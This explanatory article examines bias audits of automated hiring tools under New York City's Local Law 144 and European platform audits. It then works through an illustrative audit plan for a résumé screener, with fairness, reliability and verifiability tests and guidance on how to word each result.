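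If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two.

The table combines the rule with the city's answers to common questions in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

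| Question | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| What ratio counts as a pass? | None. This law requires no action after a low ratio, though anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Which data should the auditor use? | Historical data from real use of the tool, or test data if there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit |
| How much data is enough? | No set standard |
| How should the auditor create test data? | No set requirements, but the summary must explain the source |
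| What period should the data cover? | No set period, but the audit should explain any limit |
| Can several employers pool their data? | Yes, even for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it supplied its own or has never used the tool |
| What about small groups? | The auditor may leave groups below 2% of the data out of the ratios, but must justify this and report their size and rate |
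| What if an applicant's group is unknown? | The auditor must report how many such applicants there are, and may not infer their groups |

The phrase "statistically significant bias audit" is confusing because significance describes a result, not an audit. A perfectly fair tool should usually show no significant gap, however many applicants it handles. DCWP could have asked for enough data to detect a gap of a specified size with a specified probability, but it leaves the auditor to judge whether the data are sufficient.

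### What the published audits report

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

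An earlier study, *Null Compliance*, seems to give a much rosier picture. It reports that 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers and found that 18 had posted one. Gerchick and colleagues report that these audits amounted to 13 different reports with 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

The two results are compatible because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and were spread randomly across audits with 23 ratios each, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Neither result shows how many tools discriminate, because chance alone can produce low ratios in small groups.

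The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all involved race or race combined with sex, and none involved sex alone. This could reflect real racial disparities, or chance, which affects rates more in the smaller racial groups. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern. A reader would need confidence intervals to separate chance from bias, and the city doesn't require them.

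Several employers posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that contained many of the same numbers, probably because the auditor had pooled the employers' data. The 116 audits therefore provide less evidence than 116 independent audits would.

### Problems with the metric

Some weaknesses would remain even if every employer supplied complete data. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a critic of the first draft argued that fairness cannot be "boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that an audit must also consider whether the scores are valid. The required categories also leave out age and disability.

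The median cut-off for scoring tools also means that an auditor could follow the city's rule exactly and miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The scoring rate is 50% for both, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

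The audit firm Holistic AI raised a related problem before the city adopted the rule. In a comment included in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it warned that "bimodal" scores, which cluster around two values, can make the metric misleading. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers set their own cut-offs.

The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. For example, suppose a tool selects 8 of the 10 members (80%) of a very small group and 50% of the largest group. An auditor who considers the small group too small to be the benchmark, but still reports its ratio, will publish 1.6. Under the city's definition,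 the small group would have a ratio of 1 and the largest group 0.63.

### Problems with the sample

A better metric would not have helped the audits that used unsuitable data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about the source. In one audit that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, however biased the tool is, so such an audit reveals nothing about the tool. In another, the test data had the same selection rate for every group. The city's rules require an explanation of test data but don't require the tool to have scored anyone.

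Historical data can also mislead when a vendor pools it across employers. Suppose the résumé screener selects 30% of men and 22.5% of women at one employer, a ratio of 0.75. If the vendor combines this employer's applications with those of nine others of the same size, all of which select 30% of both men and women, the ratio rises to 0.98. The employer can publish that figure as its own audit. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and in 62% of audits they couldn't identify the job.

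Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities, because a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs can look balanced on average. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined recommendations from a pymetrics tool that screens applicants for many employers. Every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8 when all positions were pooled. When the researchers analysed each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

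*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar pattern. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But it also found five disparities between registration and hiring, including an impact ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. The study suggests that a New York audit would have missed all five. That may be too harsh, because the city's rule covers a tool at whatever stage the employer uses it, so an auditor might have examined shortlisting. Even then, pooling all salary levels could have hidden the mid-salary gap.

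Auditing every position separately is often impractical. The pymetrics study had about 2,350 applications per position, but many employers have far fewer. In its comment on the rule, the hospital system NYU Langone reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. That is about 29 per position, or two for each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. An auditor would have to group similar jobs, and the city could have required the auditor to justify the grouping.

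The city's own examples show how little data an audit can contain. In one, DCWP calculates a ratio of 0.82 from 92 men and 76 women but gives no confidence interval. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 0.60 to 1.13. The example also includes a group of four women, two of whom scored above the median, giving the group a ratio of 0.67. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.

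The 2% exclusion does not solve this problem, because it depends on a group's share of the data instead of its size. Those four women make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor must include them. In the screener's log of 20,000 applications, the auditor could leave out a group of 399 people, even though 399 is enough to estimate a selection rate of 30% to within about 4.5 percentage points. A minimum number of applicants would have made more sense. Readers can still work out an excluded group's ratio if the auditor publishes the group's size and selection rate, as the rule requires.

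Audits can also reuse old samples, because the city requires a new audit each year but not new data. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors, and some of the later reports appeared to cover the same period as the earlier ones. The reports often lacked a version number for the tool, so readers couldn't tell whether it had changed in the meantime.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

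In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In several, these applicants outnumbered those with complete information. The ratios leave them out, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could affect the results.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants have no recorded group. If s is the number of known members selected, n the number who applied and x the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

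s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

If all 50 belong to the group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150 = 27%, if the tool rejected all of them, to 90 / 150 = 60%, if it selected all of them. The audit would report 40%. If the most selected group has a rate of 45%, the reported ratio is 0.89, but the true one could be as low as 0.59.

Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 under this assumption. The researchers call the assumption unlikely to hold in practice, and it can't hold for every group at once because it counts the same unknown applicants as members of each group in turn.

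They also tried assuming that unknown applicants belong to the groups in the same proportions as known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets 10 of the 50 unknown ones. Its selection rate is then between 40 / 110 = 36% and 50 / 110 = 45%, and its ratio is at least 0.81. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%.

The 28% figure is more credible, but it is not an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because it still allows for a tool having rejected every applicant whose race is unknown. On the other hand, it could be too low if some groups are more likely to withhold their race, perhaps because they expect discrimination.

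An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer's log should show whether the tool selected each unknown applicant. Suppose it selected 18 of the 50. The group's rate is lowest if only the 32 rejected applicants belong to it (40 / 132 = 30%) and highest if only the 18 selected ones do (58 / 118 = 49%). Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting results for unknown applicants, but the city doesn't require this.

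### Audits that nobody sees

The published audits are not a random sample of hiring tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same model and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies to them.

The result is "null compliance", meaning that when an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law, decided that its tool is not covered, or has no tool. It may even have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. *Null Compliance* suggests that this freedom to withhold results may help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

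Employers with low ratios also have an incentive not to publish them, because publishing gives potential plaintiffs evidence and federal agencies have offered no protection in return. A city fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. To learn how hiring tools perform in general, a city would need a list of all of them from which to draw a random sample.

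### The case for auditors and employers

Auditors can't fix all of these problems themselves. Many employers rent their tools from vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor may have direct access to the model. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Applicants may decline to state their race, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it. That ban is defensible because inferred labels can be misleading, but it leaves auditors with few ways to fill the gaps.

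Auditors and vendors also warned the city. Holistic AI raised the problem of small samples in January 2023, and the vendor retrain.ai asked what counted as sufficient historical data and what "test data" meant. The final rule lets auditors exclude small groups and gives examples of when they may use test data, but it sets no minimum sample size. DCWP says it left test data open to allow flexibility and let best practices develop in a fast-moving field.

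Employers can also argue that the law holds software to a standard that human recruiters don't face. One commenter pointed out that a recruiter may reject a résumé after ten seconds without recording a reason. A tool with a ratio of 0.78 might improve on the process it replaced, but the required calculations don't include that comparison.

The city also did not intend the ratio as a verdict, since it set no pass mark and requires no action after a low result. This is a fair defence of an auditor who only publishes the numbers, but it is less persuasive when companies treat the audit as proof that a tool is unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published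 audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement

Weak enforcement let even clear breaches go unnoticed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

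*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that those potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI, carries out bias audits under the law and so has an interest in how the city enforces it.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but it rarely received any. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Job applicants also have trouble complaining because they seldom know how much weight an employer gives to a tool.

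DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

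The department has since gained resources and a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report on a City Council hearing.

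The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. The audit rules have changed less, and the city's page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directs employers to the original rule and frequently asked questions. More inspectors could catch missing audits and auditors with conflicts of interest, but an employer can still follow those rules and publish a pooled ratio that hides what its own tool does.

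## What does a complete audit plan look like for one system?

New York City left the sample and the pass mark open, so an auditor of the résumé screener can set both in a written plan before seeing any results. The plan below covers one claim each about fairness, reliability and verifiability. All its figures, including the tolerances and results, are invented for illustration.

### The plan

Suppose the year's 20,000 applicants divide equally into four groups: women under 40, women 40 or over, men under 40, and men 40 or over.

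| | Fairness | Reliability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every impact ratio is at least 0.80 | At most 2% of decisions change on a rerun | At least 99% of logged decisions can be reproduced |
| Metric | Lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's | Share of applications that get different decisions in two runs | Share of log entries that a controlled rerun matches |
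| Tolerance | 0.80 | 2% changed | 1% not reproduced |
| Population | The year's 20,000 decisions | Applications since the September model change | The year's 20,000 log entries |
| Sample | 1,000 from each group | 149 | 473 |
| Selection | Random within each group and month | Random | Random |
| Pass | Lower confidence limit above 0.80 | No changes | At most 1 failure |
| Fail | Upper confidence limit below 0.80 | 7 or more changes | 10 or more failures |
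| Inconclusive | Anything else | 1 to 6 changes | 2 to 9 failures |

For fairness, the plan uses selection rates because nobody has reliable labels of who was qualified. It combines sex and age because separate comparisons could miss a problem that affects only older women. If all four groups pass, so do women as a whole and older applicants as a whole, because each of those rates is an average of two of the four. The tolerance is the employer's own benchmark, and the population covers the year the employer wants to describe. The plan uses a sample instead of the whole log because the auditor takes each decision from the log but confirms the applicant's sex and age from the original application. With 1,000 cases per group, a tool that selects 30% of every group has about an 80% chance of passing.

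Comparing the lowest rate with the highest biases the result downward. This bias cannot help a bad tool pass, but it could make a good one fail, so the rule for failing divides its 5% error limit by 12, the number of ordered pairs among the four groups.

For reliability, the auditor submits each application twice, on different days, and confirms that the tool recalculates its answer instead of returning a stored one. A 2% tolerance allows about 400 of 20,000 decisions to differ on a second run. The auditor samples only applications from September onward because future applicants will face the current version. If no decisions change, 149 applications is the smallest sample that can show with 95% confidence that the tool is within the tolerance. Using the smallest sample saves the employer money but increases the risk that an acceptable tool fails, since a tool that changes only 0.5% of decisions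 has a 47% chance of passing.

The verifiability test reruns decisions with the recorded model version, settings and random seed, and with fixed batches. Without these controls, a tool that changed 2% of its decisions on a rerun would probably fail to match 99% of the log, even if the log were perfectly accurate. The 1% tolerance allows 200 bad entries a year. The plan tests 473 entries, instead of the minimum of 299, so that the system can still pass with one error. An entry also fails if the employer has lost the file needed to rerun it, because the claim is that the decision can be reproduced.

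Before the auditor draws any sample, the employer commits to the log, the model and its settings. The auditor then selects the cases using a public lottery result and a secret number committed to in advance.

An auditor's written reasons for each choice matter most where official standards are missing. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first 19 audits of large platforms under European law. There was no required sample size and no definition of a "material" error, so each audit firm applied standards it had set itself. When an auditor explains these choices, readers can question the standards as well as the results.

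### Three results and how to word them

The screener selected 310 of the 1,000 younger men in the sample, 302 of the older men, 296 of the younger women and 288 of the older women. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 28.8 / 31.0 = 0.93. The standard error of its logarithm is

√(0.690/310 + 0.712/288) = 0.069,

which falls to 0.061 because the sample includes a fifth of each group. The lower confidence limit is then

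exp(ln 0.93 − 1.64 × 0.061) = 0.84.

This is above 0.80, so the screener passes.

In the reliability test, one of the 149 decisions changed, or 0.7%. Although this is well below 2%, the result is inconclusive because the true rate could be as high as 3.1%. A tool that changed exactly 2% of its decisions would produce no more than one change in a sample of this size about 20% of the time.

In the verifiability test, 452 of the 473 reruns matched the log, six did not, and the employer had lost the files for the other 15, for a failure rate of 4.4%. If the log met the 99% standard, the chance of 21 or more failures would be less than one in a million. With 95% confidence, the auditor could reproduce at most 97.0% of the year's entries, so the log fails the standard.

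| Finding | Wording the result permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: pass | "According to the log, the screener selected every group at no less than 80% of any other group's rate (sample of 4,000; 95% confidence). The log failed a separate test." | "The screener is fair" |
| Reliability: inconclusive | "One of 149 decisions changed on a rerun. We could not establish whether the screener changes more than 2% of its decisions." | "The screener is 99.3% reliable" |
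| Verifiability: failure | "We reproduced 452 of 473 logged decisions (95.6%). The log does not meet the 99% standard (95% confidence)." | "The employer falsified its log" |

A bare "pass" can mislead. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) gives a hiring platform from the vendor Harver an overall "PASS", although one of its impact ratios is 0.75. The criteria required the company to calculate its ratios correctly and to justify any below 0.80, not to keep them all above it. The low ratio is weak evidence of bias because each group it compares has only eight people. The platform recommended six of the eight men of two or more races and all eight Asian men, so one more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.88. The criteria also called for an uncertainty analysis, but the published tables give no margins of error. Someone who sees only the word "PASS" will also miss BABL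 AI's statement that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

Suppose the 15 missing files all date from March, when the employer's storage system broke down. The European Commission requires auditors to document non-compliance that lasted for only part of the audited period. Reporting that the files went missing only in March would be fair to the employer, but the auditor could not say that the log met the standard for the rest of the year, because six of about 434 entries outside March failed, or 1.4%, which is inconclusive.

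### Why the findings should stay separate

Averaging the three results into a single "trust score", as an employer might prefer, would hide the fact that one claim failed and another is unproven. The average of 0.93, 99.3% and 95.6% is 96%, which sounds excellent. It also has no clear meaning, because an impact ratio and a share of log entries measure different things.

In European platform audits, auditors reach one of three conclusions on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They can use the comments to criticise the company's benchmarks or recommend improvements, but not to excuse a breach. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, regardless of the others.

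This rule has a large effect. In the second round of audits, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, according to KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself. Yet Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. The rule stops companies from hiding a failure behind many successes, but it gives the same label to a platform with one failure and a platform with twenty. Readers of the screener's audit would learn more from the three findings than from an average or an overall "negative".

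The findings also affect one another, because the fairness estimate relies on the log, and the log failed. Suppose 4.4% of the entries for older women record a selection when the screener had rejected the applicant. The group's true selection rate would be 28.8 − 4.4 = 24.4%, and its impact ratio would be 24.4 / 31.0 = 0.79. This assumption is pessimistic, since most of the failures were lost files, but the auditor cannot rule it out from the log alone. The European rules require audit evidence to be reliable, so an auditor should not base a "positive" conclusion on this statistical pass.

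The auditor may still be able to support the fairness finding by comparing the 4,000 sampled decisions with the emails that applicants received. If they match, the finding would hold for the decisions the employer sent out, even if nobody can reproduce them. The report should describe this check as a change to the original plan. The reliability finding doesn't need this check, because the auditor produced both decisions in each pair.

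### When the auditor cannot reach a conclusion

The European rules have no fourth category for inconclusive results, only the duty to explain why the auditor could not reach reasonable assurance.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) shows how confusing this can become. BDO, an accounting firm, withheld its conclusions on 10 provisions because the European Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. It said it lacked documents explaining the reasons and benchmarks behind the investigation. It called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", but said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The rules define "negative" as a conclusion that the company did not comply, so a reader who saw only that word could think BDO had found a violation.

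Auditors can also use missing evidence as a reason to avoid difficult judgements. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had reached negative conclusions on some of the same provisions while the investigation was under way. X did not follow FTI's recommendations on them and hired BDO the next year. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. That limitation is real, but Albert points out that withholding conclusions removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed. FTI has continued to reach firm conclusions. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year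 and rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification.

The screener's plan should therefore list the acceptable reasons for an inconclusive finding, such as too few cases or evidence that a third party refused to provide. If the employer withholds or loses evidence, that should count against the employer. The report should also state what further evidence would resolve an inconclusive finding. For the reliability claim, a new random sample of 523 applications with at most five changed decisions would be enough. A tool that really changes 0.7% of its decisions would have about an 84% chance of passing that test. The auditor should publish the results of both tests.

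### What a stranger needs to challenge the report

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of disclosures for AI audits. An audit card has six parts, and in each one the auditor should justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations. The card for the screener might look like this:

| Part | What the auditor discloses | What a stranger could then question |
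|---|---|---|
| Who | The team's expertise and earlier work on hiring tools | Whether anyone on the team understood employment testing |
| What | The model version, cut-off and jobs covered, anything excluded, and when the findings expire | Whether the audit left out the jobs with the most complaints |
| How | The dated plan, the formulas, the counts for every group and all missing cases | The choice of metric, the tolerance and the arithmetic |
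| Access and resources | Which records and systems the auditor could use, plus the time and budget | Whether the auditor could have noticed a missing log entry |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, other business between them, and confidentiality terms | Whether the employer had dropped a stricter auditor |
| Review | Who checked the report, what the employer redacted, and how to submit corrections | Whether the reviewers were independent |

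The counts are especially useful because anyone who knows that the screener selected 310 of 1,000 younger men and 288 of 1,000 older women can recalculate the ratio and its lower limit. With the committed list of cases, the lottery result and the auditor's secret number, they can also check that the auditor drew the right sample.

Few auditors disclose this much. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published from 2023 to 2025. Seven described the auditors' access or resources, and three gave details about how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Five included instructions for the public to submit feedback or corrections. None described what would make its findings out of date.

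Platform audits have similar gaps. BDO's audit report on X includes an appendix on sampling methodology, but it gives no sample sizes and refers readers to the descriptions of individual tests. BDO's agreement with X is marked confidential, and the report says only X and the regulators should rely on it.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards take time to prepare, which could burden small auditors, and that readers may be unable to verify what an auditor discloses. An employer may also have good reasons to keep some details private, such as applicants' names. The auditor can redact these and state what is missing.

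### When the findings expire

A finding about last year's decisions remains a finding about last year. But the employer will want to use it to reassure next month's applicants, and that is reasonable only while the screener and its use stay much the same. Staufer and colleagues suggest listing the changes that would make an audit obsolete, such as substantial retraining, new components or a new setting. For the screener, the list could be:

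| Change | Findings that stop applying to current use |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | All three |
| New instructions, scoring weights or cut-off | Fairness and reliability |
| New hosting software or hardware | Reliability and verifiability |
| New kinds of job, or a marked shift in who applies | Fairness and reliability |
| A new logging or storage system | Verifiability, and any fairness estimate based on the new log |
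| Twelve months have passed | All three |

The model changed in September, so the fairness finding covers a year in which applicants faced two versions of the screener. The employer cannot present it as a result for the current version. A finding for that version would require a separate sample of decisions made since September.

Audit results depend on a system's settings as much as on its model. Harver's customers can change the weights and the cut-off for recommending a candidate, but BABL AI reports results for only one cut-off, the 46th percentile. An employer that recommends only the top tenth of candidates would learn little from the reported ratios.

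The employer's commitment helps outsiders detect changes to the model, instructions or settings, but not changes in who applies. The plan needs a separate trigger for changes in applicants, such as a shift of 10 percentage points in any job type's share of applications. The auditor should also set an expiry date, such as New York's one-year limit, in case a change goes unnoticed.

After a minor update, the auditor can avoid the expense of a full audit by running a fresh random sample of 1,000 applications from each group through both the old and the new version. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident, for each group separately, that the update affects less than about 0.3% of decisions. Even if every such change went against older women and in favour of younger men, the lower limit on the impact ratio would fall only from 0.84 to about 0.82. If many decisions change, the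 auditor needs to draw a new sample and repeat the full fairness test.
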